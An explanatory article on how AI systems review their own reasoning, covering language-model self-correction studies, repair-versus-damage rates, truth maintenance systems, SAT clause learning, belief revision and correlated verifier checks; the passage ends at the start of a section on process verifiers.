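# How AI systems review their own reasoning to find and repair contradictions

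## What it means for a system to review its own reasoning

A computer program that reasons usually produces intermediate steps before its answer. A theorem prover records the formulas it derives, and a language model (a program trained to predict text) writes out its working in sentences and equations. This record is called a reasoning trace or, for a language model, also a chain of thought. In self-review, a system examines its own trace to find and repair errors without access to the correct answer. Some errors are internal inconsistencies, meaning that two steps cannot both be true or that a conclusion does not follow from the steps before it. Other errors conflict with nothing else in the trace, so the system is less likely to find them by rereading alone.

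The practical reason for studying self-review is that good outside feedback is often unavailable. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives this reason and also asks why a model that can correct its answer did not write the correct one at first. A common reply is that recognising an error may be easier than avoiding it. This hypothesis should not be taken for granted, because asking models to revise their answers lowered accuracy in the paper's experiments.

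### Adding text and deleting steps

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PENCIL* (Yang, Srebro and colleagues, 2025) describes the process as a function that takes the sequence so far, computes one more token and adds it to the end. The model applies this function once for each token it writes, and never removes earlier tokens. As *Reviser* (Diab, 2026) puts it, "a mistake can only be followed by more text". A model that has written "3 × 4 = 14" therefore corrects itself by adding something like "wait, that should be 12". The 14 stays in the context, the text from which the model computes every later token.

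A search program can literally step back, or backtrack, by returning to an earlier step, discarding what followed, and continuing differently. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives the example of combining 2, 3 and 5, using each once, to make 10. The program first tries 2 × 5 = 10, which leaves 10 and 3. It combines these to get 13 and 7, which both miss the target, so it restores the original three numbers. It then tries 2 × 3, which also fails, and then 2 + 3 = 5, which leads to 5 + 5 = 10. The program keeps nothing from the failed attempts except a record of which options it has used up.

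Language models can imitate backtracking search in writing. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, turned whole searches, including dead ends, into single strings of text and trained a model on them. In this written form, the dead ends remain visible to the model. Whether a search should turn back depends only on its current state, but Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, found that a small model trained on full search records could decide differently in identical states when the histories differed. Failed attempts left in the text also harm ordinary written reasoning. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) reports that removing a failed branch from a partial trace raised the accuracy of what followed by roughly 8–14%. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports that wrong drafts biased later reasoning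 towards similar errors even when the context marked them as wrong.

Some systems get around the restriction. In *Tree of Thoughts* (2023), an outside program keeps or drops partial solutions that the model writes. Yang and colleagues' system erases the working of a finished sub-problem and keeps its result. On logic puzzles with ten variables, this cut the longest sequence from 13,804 tokens to 2,507. Diab's experimental model can move a cursor and delete text. After training on deliberate mistakes, it deleted an accidentally repeated token with a probability of about 0.86, but it rarely caught a wrong word that looked plausible. Diffusion language models fill in many positions at once over several rounds. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) explains that the plain version never revisits a filled position, but other versions can revise one by blanking it out again. *Beyond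 Replacement* (2026) adds insertion and deletion to such models.

Training can also change how often and how well a model reviews its steps. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out actions and receives a numerical reward for the result, and is then adjusted to make well-rewarded actions more likely. For a language model, the actions are the tokens or steps it writes, and the reward often comes only at the end, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

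### Three faulty traces

Suppose a box of 6 pens costs 4 dollars, and Ana buys 3 boxes with a 20-dollar note. How much change does she get? The boxes cost 3 × 4 = 12 dollars, so her change is 20 − 12 = 8 dollars. Here are three ways to get it wrong.

| Trace | Steps | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | "The boxes cost 3 × 4 = 12 dollars. Ana spent 15 dollars on the boxes, so her change is 20 − 15 = 5." | 5 |
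| False equation | "The boxes cost 3 × 4 = 14 dollars, so her change is 20 − 14 = 6." | 6 |
| Wrong plan | "3 × 6 = 18, and 20 − 18 = 2, so her change is 2." | 2 |

A check that compares the steps with one another exposes the contradiction, since Ana cannot have spent both 12 and 15 dollars. It misses the false equation, 3 × 4 = 14, because the rest of that trace uses 14 consistently. A calculator catches the false equation but misses the contradiction, because both equations in the contradictory trace are true. Neither check catches the wrong plan. To find that error, a reviewer has to return to the question and see that 18 is a number of pens, so it cannot be subtracted from 20 dollars. Knowing that the answer is 8 is enough to reject all three traces, but not to locate the error in any of them.

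A reasoning trace is consistent if its steps do not contradict one another, and correct if they also fit the problem. A contradictory trace must contain at least one false statement, but a consistent trace can be wrong throughout. Which errors count as contradictions depends on the checker's premises. If these include the rules of arithmetic, 3 × 4 = 14 is a contradiction. If they also include a formal statement of what a box costs, so is the wrong plan. Much of the work in building a checker is supplying such premises.

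*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, a survey by Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), draws finer distinctions by judging each step on four criteria: whether it agrees with the information in the question, whether its inferences and calculations are correct, whether earlier steps supply what it needs, and whether it helps to reach the answer. A step can meet one criterion and fail another. A correct final answer doesn't show that the steps are correct, because errors can cancel, as in "3 × 4 = 14, and 20 − 14 = 8", which gives the right value for 20 − 3 × 4. The survey cites a benchmark on which invalid traces with correct answers reached 51.8% for olympiad-level problems. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) therefore recommends checking steps mechanically wherever possible, such as by recomputing the arithmetic or running a proof checker. These checks can still pass a wrong solution, as the wrong-plan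 trace shows. *Guarded Repair for Harm-Aware Post-hoc Replacement of LLM Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar failure in a real system, which accepted a revised solution whose equations supported its answer even though the answer was wrong.

### Four operations

Self-review involves detecting an error, locating it, repairing it, and deciding whether to keep the repair. Studies often measure only the end result, so they don't show which step failed.

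A model can recognise that an answer is wrong and fail to repair it, or repair an answer without recognising that it was wrong. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave three older models their own wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 recognised 137 of its 168 wrong solutions as wrong but repaired only 45 when asked to check and correct them. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 15 of 148 but repaired 43, which is possible because a model can solve the problem again and replace a wrong answer without noticing the error. The study is small and the models are out of date, but the distinction between detection and repair does not depend on its results. A model can also detect errors that do not exist. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials science questions, 69.6% of the cases in which review spoiled a right answer occurred because the model objected to something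 that was not a fault.

A reviewer that notices that 12 and 15 dollars conflict must still work out which figure is wrong, because later steps will build on the one it keeps. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, had models identify the first wrong step in their own incorrect solutions, cut the trace there and write a new continuation. The new attempt was 2.7 times likelier to succeed when the part kept was free of errors than when it still contained the true first mistake. That mistake was identified by agreement among three other language models, so the figure is better evidence for a comparison than for an absolute claim. *FoE* (2026) likewise found that correcting a later step left the original error in context, where it soon produced new ones. A poor guess at the location may be worse than none. When Li gave each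 model its own guess as a hint, repairs fell from 45 to 26 for GPT-3.5 and from 43 to 19 for Claude 3 Haiku. According to the abstract, such hints hurt every model, but the third, DeepSeek, went from 5 repairs to 8 out of 30, numbers too small to support much of a conclusion.

A model can know exactly which step is wrong and still not know how to fix it. If the faulty step is "3 × 6", the model must still work out that the price was what mattered. A good repair can also be lost. *BiVerify* (2026), which describes a method of repeated checking for mathematics, counted 288 wrong answers that became right at some point in the process, but 27 of them were wrong again by the end. Guarded Repair therefore makes acceptance a separate step. In one of its cases, the automatic checks wrongly flagged a correct answer, 803, and the model produced a replacement, which the acceptance rule rejected.

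### Where the error signal comes from

Each of these operations needs some signal that a step is bad. The table lists the main sources of such signals and the faulty traces each source could expose.

| Source of the signal | What it could expose in the pen problem | Self-review? |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same context | All three errors in principle, as far as the model's own judgement reaches | Yes |
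| Same model, fresh context | The same, without the earlier conversation to sway the verdict | Yes |
| Separately trained verifier | Errors resembling those in its training examples | Borderline: outside the model that wrote the trace, but often part of the same product |
| Different model | All three in principle, with different blind spots | No: external feedback |
| Program or proof checker | The false equation; the contradiction and the wrong plan only after someone has formalised the claims and the question | No for a language model; yes for a logic-based program with its own checker |
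| Known answer | That each final answer is wrong, but not where; errors that cancel escape | No: external feedback |

The first two rows cover intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises by its own judgement, without a tool, label, second model or human. A fresh context usually means a verifier pass, a separate run in which the model reads a finished solution, lists its faults and gives a verdict. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared reviews in fresh and original sessions, using 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation script, all written and reviewed by the same model. On F1, a score that combines the share of errors found with the share of complaints that were justified, a fresh session reached 28.6% and a single review in the original session 27.1%, a gap that chance could explain. Only a second review in the original session was clearly worse,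 at 21.7%. If Song had not excluded one run with doubtful records, the fresh session would have looked significantly better than a single same-session review. Both kinds of single review found little more than a third of the planted internal contradictions.

Adding a review by a different model can catch more errors, though it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the models being different. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found that one fresh review by the original model plus one by another model caught 56.7% of the same planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh reviews by the original. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may reflect that model's ability.

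Researchers define "self-correction" differently. Huang and colleagues count feedback from humans, tools and other models as external. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) also counts separately trained critics as external, but uses "self-correcting" for the whole field. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also includes correction that uses tools, and reserves "intrinsic" for correction without outside feedback. These differences cause confusion about methods such as Reflexion, in which a model writes notes on its failed attempts. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) lists Reflexion as both intrinsic and external, while Huang and colleagues object that its reported gains on reasoning relied on known answers. The label matters because, as *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) points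 out, an improvement made with outside feedback does not show that a model can recognise its own mistakes.

### Repair rate and damage rate

Review can repair wrong answers, but it can also damage right ones. The repair rate R is the share of reviewed wrong answers that become right, and the damage rate D is the share of reviewed right answers that become wrong. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, a review with R = 40% and D = 10% repairs 12 answers and damages 7, so the score rises to 75. If the model starts with 90 right answers, review at the same rates repairs 4 and damages 9, so the score falls to 85. If it starts with 80, review repairs 8 and damages 8, so the score doesn't change.

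If a share p of the answers are right at the start, and review repairs a share R of the wrong answers and damages a share D of the right ones, accuracy changes by (1 − p)R − pD. The change is positive only when p is below R/(R + D). Reitich (2026) derives this formula in *Correction and Corruption* and shows that, for review to improve accuracy, the repair rate must exceed three times the damage rate when initial accuracy is 75%, and nineteen times when it is 95%. Samanta and colleagues' fully autonomous system repaired 10.8% of wrong answers and damaged 3.9% of right ones. At those pooled rates, review raises accuracy only when fewer than about 73% of the first answers are right.

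The net score alone doesn't show how many wrong answers a model corrected or how many right answers it made wrong. In one of Reitich's tests, the model Llama 3.2 solved 500 arithmetic problems again after receiving another model's worked solutions. This is external feedback, but the changes are counted the same way as in self-review. Llama 3.2 corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers (40%) but made 114 of its 419 right answers wrong, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%.

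Papers use different names and denominators for the repair and damage rates. Reitich calls them correction and corruption. *When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026) reaches the same break-even rule, but applies it to individual facts within an answer rather than to whole answers. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026), on speech recognition, gives "repair" as a percentage of all tokens in the reference text, so its figures look tiny next to a repair rate as defined here. A verifier pass that gives a verdict and changes nothing has no repair or damage rate. Its typical failure is false acceptance, which means judging a flawed solution to be correct.

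## Proofs about logic-based systems that undo contradictions

Since the 1970s, programmers have built systems that reason in formal logic and detect and undo contradictions in their own steps. These systems record what each conclusion was derived from and use that record when a contradiction appears. Researchers have proved that, for some of these systems, the search always ends with the correct answer.

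### Tracing a contradiction to its assumptions

A truth maintenance system records the inferences made by another program, the problem solver. For each inference, the problem solver sends it a justification, which lists the statements used and the statement that follows from them. *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) shows how a program can follow these justifications back from any belief to the assumptions that support it. If the belief is a contradiction, those assumptions cannot all be true. Doyle called this method dependency-directed backtracking.

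In the contradictory trace about Ana's pens, the boxes cost 12 dollars but Ana spent 15 dollars on them. The 12 is justified by the calculation of 3 boxes at 4 dollars each, but the 15 has no justification, so the system would treat it as an assumption. If the facts in the question are fixed, the system must retract the 15 and "her change is 5", which depends on it. It keeps the 12, from which the program can calculate 20 − 12 = 8.

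The simpler method, chronological backtracking, undoes the latest choice first, even if that choice didn't contribute to the contradiction. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) compares the two methods on a small puzzle. Three variables x, y and z can each be 0 or 1. A slow calculation turns x into a number a, y into b and z into c. In a solution, a must differ from b, and b must differ from c. Testing all eight combinations from scratch takes 24 slow calculations. Chronological backtracking takes 14, because it keeps the results for x and y while it changes z.

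Eight of those 14 are still unnecessary. When x and y are both 0, a equals b, which no value of z can change. A chronological program that has just tried z = 0 still tries z = 1. It also erases its results for z when it returns to y, and must recalculate them later. With dependency records, the program goes straight back to y and reuses the old results. It also stores the combination "x = 0 and y = 0", which de Kleer calls a nogood, so it never tries the two together again. It finds the same solutions as an exhaustive search because it skips only combinations that a known contradiction rules out.

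### Keeping several sets of assumptions at once

Doyle's system marked one consistent set of statements as believed at a time. De Kleer objects that this makes it hard to compare rival solutions and stops work on one of two conflicting assumptions, even though conclusions from either alone may be useful. Removing one contradiction often produced others, so a statement could switch between believed and not believed many times before the system settled.

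His alternative, the assumption-based truth maintenance system, labels every statement with the smallest sets of assumptions from which it follows. Suppose "x + y = 1" follows from {A, B} or from {B, C, D}, and "x = 1" follows from {A, C} or from {D, E}. The problem solver infers that y = 0. To label this statement, the system joins each set for the first premise with each set for the second, which gives {A, B, C}, {A, B, D, E}, {A, B, C, D} and {B, C, D, E}. If the system has already recorded that A, B and E conflict, it removes {A, B, D, E}. It also removes {A, B, C, D}, because {A, B, C} is enough. The label for y = 0 then contains {A, B, C} and {B, C, D, E}.

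After each update, de Kleer's algorithm guarantees four properties of every label:

- Soundness: the statement follows from each set in the label.
- Completeness: every consistent set of assumptions that implies the statement contains one of the sets in the label.
- Consistency: no set in the label leads to a contradiction.
- Minimality: no set in the label contains another.

The updating must end because the number of assumptions is finite. But n assumptions can form 2ⁿ sets, so in the worst case the labels become unmanageable. De Kleer still considers the method practical with 1,000 assumptions, because contradictions usually involve only a few assumptions and each contradiction rules out every larger set that contains them.

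The labels also limit the harm a contradiction can do. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, which is why earlier systems removed every one. Suppose A implies b, C implies d, and A and C together imply e. If b and d conflict, de Kleer's system withdraws only e, the one conclusion that needs both assumptions. It keeps b under A and d under C.

### Learning a clause from a conflict

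Satisfiability (SAT) solvers apply the same ideas to a narrower problem. A solver receives a list of clauses, each offering alternatives such as "not a, or b", and looks for a way to set each variable to true or false so that every clause has at least one true alternative. Engineers use SAT solvers for tasks such as checking hardware and software designs. The dominant method, conflict-driven clause learning, adds a new clause to the list each time the search fails. In *Solving SAT and SAT Modulo Theories*, Nieuwenhuis, Oliveras and Tinelli (2006) say that improvements of this kind made it possible to solve industrial problems with tens of thousands of variables and millions of clauses.

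Take two clauses:

1. not a, or not b, or c
2. not a, or not b, or not c

After each choice, the solver fills in any values that the clauses force. Each choice opens a new level, and a forced value belongs to the level at which the solver can first derive it. Suppose the solver chooses a, then a variable x that appears in neither clause, then b.

| Step | Level | What the solver does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
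| 1 | 1 | Chooses a = true | Nothing forced |
| 2 | 2 | Chooses x = true | Nothing forced |
| 3 | 3 | Chooses b = true | Clause 1 forces c = true |
| 4 | 3 | Checks clause 2 | Conflict: all three alternatives are false |
| 5 | 3 | Combines clauses 1 and 2 | Learned clause: not a, or not b |
| 6 | 1 | Jumps back to the level of a | Removes the values of c, b and x |
| 7 | 1 | Applies the learned clause | Forces b = false |

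Step 5 applies the resolution rule. One clause contains c and the other contains "not c". Since c cannot be both true and false, one of the remaining alternatives must hold, and here both clauses leave "not a, or not b". The variable x is absent from the learned clause because it played no part in the conflict. The solver then returns to level 1, the earliest level at which the new clause forces a value. At that level a is already true, so b must be false.

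Chronological backtracking would have kept x and switched b to false, which also solves this small problem. Its weakness appears when a itself is wrong. Add two more clauses:

3. not a, or b, or d
4. not a, or b, or not d

Now b = false also fails, because clause 3 requires d to be true and clause 4 requires it to be false. A chronological search reaches two conflicts with x true, then the same two with x false, before it abandons a = true. If it assigned ten irrelevant variables between a and b, it would reach 2,048 conflicts. A solver with clause learning reaches only two in either case. After the first conflict, it jumps back to level 1 and derives b = false. The second conflict then depends on a alone, so the solver learns "not a" and never tries a = true again.

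A single conflict can yield several valid clauses. In *Conflict-Driven Clause Learning SAT Solvers*, Marques-Silva, Lynce and Malik (2008) work through a conflict at level 5 of a search. If the solver traces the conflict all the way back to its own choices, it gets a clause with three alternatives and could return to level 3. If it stops earlier, at a forced value that lies on every path from the latest choice to the conflict, the clause has only two alternatives and the solver can return to level 2. Most modern solvers stop at the first such value they reach when tracing back from the conflict, because this gives the longest jump.

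### What researchers have proved, and the cost

A solver is sound if any values it reports satisfy every clause and it reports that there is no solution only when none exists. It is complete if it can reach a verdict on every list of clauses. Clause learning preserves both properties. As Marques-Silva and colleagues explain, each learned clause follows from the earlier ones by resolution, so adding it cannot exclude a solution.

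Nieuwenhuis and colleagues prove the properties for a whole family of solvers by reducing the search to a few rules. If a clause is false and the solver has made no choices, there is no solution. If a clause is false and there are choices to undo, some clause always justifies a jump back. A jump discards values, which seems to undo progress, so their proof that the search ends uses a measure of progress that gives most weight to values derived early in the search. In the example, the solver loses x, b and c at levels 2 and 3 but gains a forced value for b at level 1, which counts as progress. Such progress cannot continue forever because the number of variables is finite.

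Practical solvers add features that could break these proofs. They delete learned clauses to save memory, and they occasionally abandon all current choices and restart. According to Nieuwenhuis's slides *Abstract DPLL and Abstract DPLL Modulo Theories*, the search still ends as long as the solver does not learn and forget clauses endlessly. Restarts can make a search incomplete if each run is too short to finish. To prevent this, Marques-Silva and colleagues mention allowing longer and longer runs or keeping at least one learned clause from each run.

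Proofs about solvers may contain mistakes, so Marić and Janičić (2011) wrote theirs in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks each step of a proof. *Formalization of Abstract State Transition Systems for SAT* proves soundness, completeness and termination for both the classical procedure and its modern successors. The proofs cover abstract descriptions of the solvers, so a programming error in a particular solver could still produce a wrong verdict.

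A user can guard against such errors by checking the individual answer. If the solver reports a solution, the user substitutes the values into the clauses. If it reports that there is none, the learned clauses supply a refutation, a chain of resolution steps that ends in a contradiction. Suppose someone adds a fifth clause to the example, stating simply that a is true. The refutation then has four steps:

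1. Clauses 1 and 2 give "not a, or not b".
2. Clauses 3 and 4 give "not a, or b".
3. These two results give "not a".
4. "Not a" contradicts clause 5.

A separate program can check every line of a refutation without repeating the search or assuming the solver is correct. Marques-Silva and colleagues note that extracting the refutation takes time and memory proportional to the number of learned clauses.

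In the worst case, that number grows exponentially with the number of variables, so the search may take impractically long even though it must eventually end. Deleting clauses limits memory use, but the worst-case time is still exponential. No known algorithm solves every satisfiability problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, and whether one exists is the open P versus NP question.

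### Choosing which premise to drop

A SAT solver undoes only its own choices, never the clauses it received. The learned clause "not a, or not b" does not determine which of the two choices is wrong. The solver changes b first because it chose b later, and it can still change a if that fails. The order affects how long the search takes but not the verdict, because the solver eventually tries or rules out every possibility.

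When the premises themselves conflict, logic alone does not determine which one to drop. Suppose a system believes that Ana bought 3 boxes, that each box costs 4 dollars, and that if both are true, she paid 12 dollars. A receipt then shows that she paid some other amount. The system can restore consistency by dropping any one of the three beliefs. The contradiction is the same whether she bought a different number of boxes, the price was different, or she got a discount, so that the rule about the total did not apply.

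The best-known theory of such changes is the AGM theory, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. Its guiding idea is minimal change, which means that a reasoner should accept the new fact, restore consistency and otherwise keep as much as possible of what it believed. The theory states this idea as a set of postulates. For instance, the revised beliefs must include the new fact and must be consistent unless the new fact contradicts itself. If the new fact conflicts with none of its beliefs, the reasoner should just add it. To accept "not C" when it believes C, the reasoner gives up C and enough other beliefs that the rest no longer imply C, then adds "not C".

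The postulates do not determine which beliefs to give up. They even permit a reasoner to respond to any conflict by discarding everything it believed and keeping only the new fact and its consequences, which is far from a minimal change. A cautious method that keeps only the beliefs common to every maximal consistent option has the same result here, because the options are to keep A and B, A and the rule, or B and the rule, and no belief appears in all three. To do better, the reasoner needs a ranking of its beliefs by how reluctant it is to give them up, and this ranking has to come from somewhere other than the contradiction. For example, if the reasoner trusts the price list and the count of boxes more than the rule, it drops the rule.

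Further evidence can also settle which assumption is wrong. De Kleer describes LOCAL, a program that finds faults in electronic circuits. It assumes that each component works and predicts the resulting voltages and currents. When a prediction conflicts with a measurement, the program traces the conflict to a set of components, at least one of which must be faulty. To narrow the set, an engineer takes another measurement, ideally the one that would reveal most about the components not yet checked. A system that cannot get new measurements may be unable to do better than a set of suspects.

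Whether the system records its reasons for a belief also matters. The AGM theory treats beliefs as a set closed under logical consequence and doesn't distinguish premises from what follows from them. Its recovery postulate requires that giving up a belief and then adding it back restore all the original beliefs. Suppose someone believes that an animal is a poodle and therefore a dog, and then gives up both beliefs. If she later learns that it is a terrier, she can again conclude that it is a dog, but the recovery postulate would also restore her belief that it is a poodle. A truth maintenance system avoids this by recording "terrier" as the new justification for "dog" and leaving "poodle" without support.

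### What a language model's prose trace lacks

The guarantees apply only to statements written in an exact form. A solver for clauses cannot process the sentence "her change is 2". Nieuwenhuis and colleagues extend their method to formulas about integers and other mathematical objects, but someone must still write each claim as a formula. Some researchers have language models translate their own statements into formulas for a solver. The proofs then apply to the formulas but do not show that the translation is faithful. Even if the translation is perfect, the premises may be false. A solver given the wrong price for a box will derive the wrong change through valid steps.

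The system also needs a record of which earlier statements each conclusion depends on, and ordinary prose supplies this only in part. Words like "so" and "therefore" present one step as the reason for another, but they are part of the text the model writes, and there is no separate record to check them against. After finding an error in step 3, a reviewer must work out whether step 7 relied on it. A solver also removes the failed values and keeps only a short clause recording what went wrong, whereas a language model's failed attempts usually stay in its context.

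The proofs depend most on an exact test for contradiction. A clause is false when all its alternatives are false, and a program can check this without judgement. A language model that compares two of its own sentences can overlook a conflict or report one that does not exist. In a clause-learning search, an overlooked conflict may lead the system to accept a false solution. A wrongly reported conflict may lead it to learn a false clause and exclude a correct solution from the rest of the search. Proofs about random backtracking with a fallible verifier therefore need an assumption about how large the verifier's errors can be.

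## Proofs about reviewers that make mistakes

Researchers can still prove results about a reviewer that makes mistakes if they know how often it makes them or can put an upper limit on their size. The simplest results need only the repair rate R and the damage rate D.

### When to act on a flag

A system does not have to revise every answer. It can run a detector first and revise only the answers that the detector flags. Suppose it flags N answers, of which a share π are wrong. Revision then repairs πNR answers and damages (1 − π)ND, so the number of right answers changes by

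N × (πR − (1 − π)D).

*Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) proves that revising flagged answers increases the expected number of correct answers only if π, the share of flagged answers that are wrong, is greater than D/(R + D). Here R is the chance that revision repairs a wrong answer, and D is the chance that it damages a correct one. With R = 20% and D = 10%, more than a third of the flagged answers must be wrong for revision to help. If 15 of 30 flagged answers are wrong, revision repairs 3 and damages 1.5 on average. If only 6 are wrong, it repairs 1.2 and damages 2.4.

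Reviewing every answer is the same as flagging every answer, so the earlier rule applies, and review raises accuracy only if the starting accuracy is below R/(R + D). At these rates the limit is about 67%. If a model starts with 80 of 100 answers right, review repairs 4 of the 20 wrong answers and damages 8 of the 80 right ones, so accuracy falls to 76%.

Results for two models in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) show how much the effect of review depends on initial accuracy. Both models repaired 35% of their wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B damaged 19% of its right answers on school mathematics problems, yet its accuracy rose by 25.5 percentage points because few of its first answers were right. Llama-3.1-70B damaged only 5% of its right answers on yes/no questions about a text, but its accuracy fell by 1.1 points because it started at 89%, and at its rates of repair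 and damage, review helps only below about 87%.

A better detector prevents damage but does not make the model better at repair. Even if every flagged answer is wrong, the gain is only NR. Hegde concludes that limited repair ability was the main obstacle for the older model in her experiments. Her formula gives the exact gain when R and D are measured on the flagged answers themselves. It only estimates what a better detector would achieve, because that detector would flag different errors, which might be easier or harder to repair.

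A detector can also block useful revisions. In Zhang's study, revising every answer raised one model's accuracy on a causal reasoning test from 56% to 84%. When a filter decided from the first answer whether to revise, accuracy stayed at 56%. For another model answering yes/no questions, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 81% to 72%, while a filter raised it to 86%. Zhang calls the filter results exploratory because the surviving records do not show that every filter was tested on data not used to build it. The comparison still shows why a detector has to beat both revising nothing and revising everything.

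### Repeated review

If a model reviews all its answers again, the rule applies to the new accuracy. Let a be the accuracy before a review and a′ the accuracy after it. Right answers that survive and wrong answers that the model repairs add up to

a′ = a(1 − D) + (1 − a)R.

If R and D stay constant, accuracy approaches R/(R + D), whatever its starting value. This is also the break-even accuracy from the first review. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to the limit by 1 − R − D, which is 0.7 when R = 20% and D = 10%.

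| Number of reviews | Accuracy, starting at 80% | Accuracy, starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 76.0% | 55.0% |
| 2 | 73.2% | 58.5% |
| 3 | 71.2% | 61.0% |
| 5 | 68.9% | 63.9% |
| Limit | 66.7% | 66.7% |

When accuracy is at its limit, the model still changes its answers. Of 300 answers, 200 are right and 100 are wrong, and each review makes 20 right answers wrong and corrects 20 wrong ones. Accuracy approaches 100% only if D is zero, meaning that reviews never make a right answer wrong, for example because someone who knows the correct answers stops the model from revising them.

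Yang, Zhang and colleagues published and tested this recurrence in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025). They call R the critique score and 1 − D the confidence level, terms from *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024). They measured both rates in one round of review and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds, for eight models and eight sets of questions. The predictions were close to the measured curves. When they changed the initial accuracy, the final accuracy stayed the same, as the formula implies. Reitich says that Liu and Meng independently derived the same rule for the change in accuracy, in 2026.

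The test conditions were favourable because the model saw only the question and its latest answer in each round, so earlier attempts could not influence it. In an ordinary conversation, those attempts stay in the context, and the rates may change from round to round. The models tested, which included GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, are also old now.

Other experiments found little benefit from later rounds. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025), accuracy rarely kept rising after the first one or two rounds, and often fluctuated slightly. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) reports that up to five rounds of revision added almost no information after the first. A model would produce this pattern if it started close to its limit or if it could not repair its remaining errors.

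In the second case, the repair rate is not constant. Suppose a model has 100 wrong answers and never damages a right one. In each round, it has a 40% chance of repairing each of 50 wrong answers and no chance of repairing the other 50. On average, the first review repairs 20 answers, or 20%, and the second repairs 12 of the remaining 80, or 15%. A forecast based on the first round would predict that the model eventually repairs every answer, but it can never repair more than half. Yang and colleagues found that the overall rates were stable in their tests, but one round of measurement may not be enough elsewhere.

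### Errors that every check misses

A similar problem affects verifier passes. Suppose a system returns an answer only if five passes all accept it, and each pass accepts 30% of wrong answers. If the passes make their mistakes independently, all five accept only 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%, of wrong answers.

Now suppose that 10% of the wrong answers contain errors that no pass can detect. Each pass accepts about 22% of the other wrong answers, so the overall false acceptance rate is still 30%. A single pass gives the same rate in both cases, but after five passes about 10% of the wrong answers remain.

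*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) proves general results about such series of checks. In the paper's model, each wrong answer has its own probability α of passing a check, and repeated checks of the same answer are independent given α. The share of wrong answers that pass all k checks is therefore the average of αᵏ. The table compares three cases in which α averages 30%. In the middle column, α varies smoothly between answers, with a correlation of 0.3 between two verdicts on the same wrong answer.

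| Number of checks | Wrong answers accepted: same α for all | α varies between answers | 10% undetectable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 15% | 14% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 4.9% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% | 10% |

Later checks are less useful because earlier ones have already caught the easy errors. In the last column, 30 of every 100 wrong answers pass the first check, and 10 of those 30 are undetectable. The second check accepts almost half of the 30. After five checks, nearly all the remaining errors are undetectable. If half of all answers start out right and the checks never reject a right answer, at most 91% of accepted answers will be right, however many checks the system adds.

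When checks sometimes reject right answers, adding more checks can eventually lower the share of accepted answers that are right. Han gives an example in which half of the answers are right at the start, and each check accepts on average 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The share is 69% after one check and 79% after five, but falls to 62% after twenty. Fewer right answers than wrong ones are almost certain to pass any given check here, so a long series of checks eventually removes the remaining right answers faster than the remaining wrong ones.

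Taking a majority vote does not solve the problem. *A Model-Conditional Audit of Decision-Valid Quotienting for Repeated LLM Verifiers* (2026) simulated votes among five verdicts, keeping each verdict's error rate at 35%. When the errors were independent, voting raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on right answers and on wrong answers) from 0.66 to 0.77. The gain shrank as the errors became more dependent, and in the worst case the vote was slightly less accurate than a single verdict. *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) proves that if all rounds of self-critique share the same causes of failure, further rounds cannot add independent evidence about whether an answer is right.

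There is evidence that language models do repeat their errors. Tan, Sun and colleagues, in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied cases in which a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample. Larger models make far fewer errors that vary from sample to sample, but the repeated errors do not decline in the same way. Comparing several answers from the same model may therefore miss them.

Han recommends making the checks less alike, for example by using a different family of models or a tool, instead of adding more of the same. Song's results fit this advice, since a second model caught more planted errors than another review by the original model. They are weak support, however, because the published comparison used one of the more favourable combinations of runs, and the runs varied a great deal. Three fresh reviews by the original model matched 56, 37 and 29 errors.

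Blind spots can also persist through training. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) models a system that learns from the errors its verifier catches. Training can eliminate the detectable errors, but the errors the verifier misses decline only if what the system learns carries over to them. If the system also trains on wrong answers that the verifier accepted, it reinforces those errors. The model assumes that the verifier's blind spots stay the same, which the paper describes as its least realistic assumption.

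### Small errors in a process verifier

The checks so far apply to complete answers. A process verifier scores an unfinished solution, so a system can abandon a bad start early. But the system then relies on many scores for each answer, and small errors in them can build up. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) show how this happens and prove that random backtracking can prevent it.

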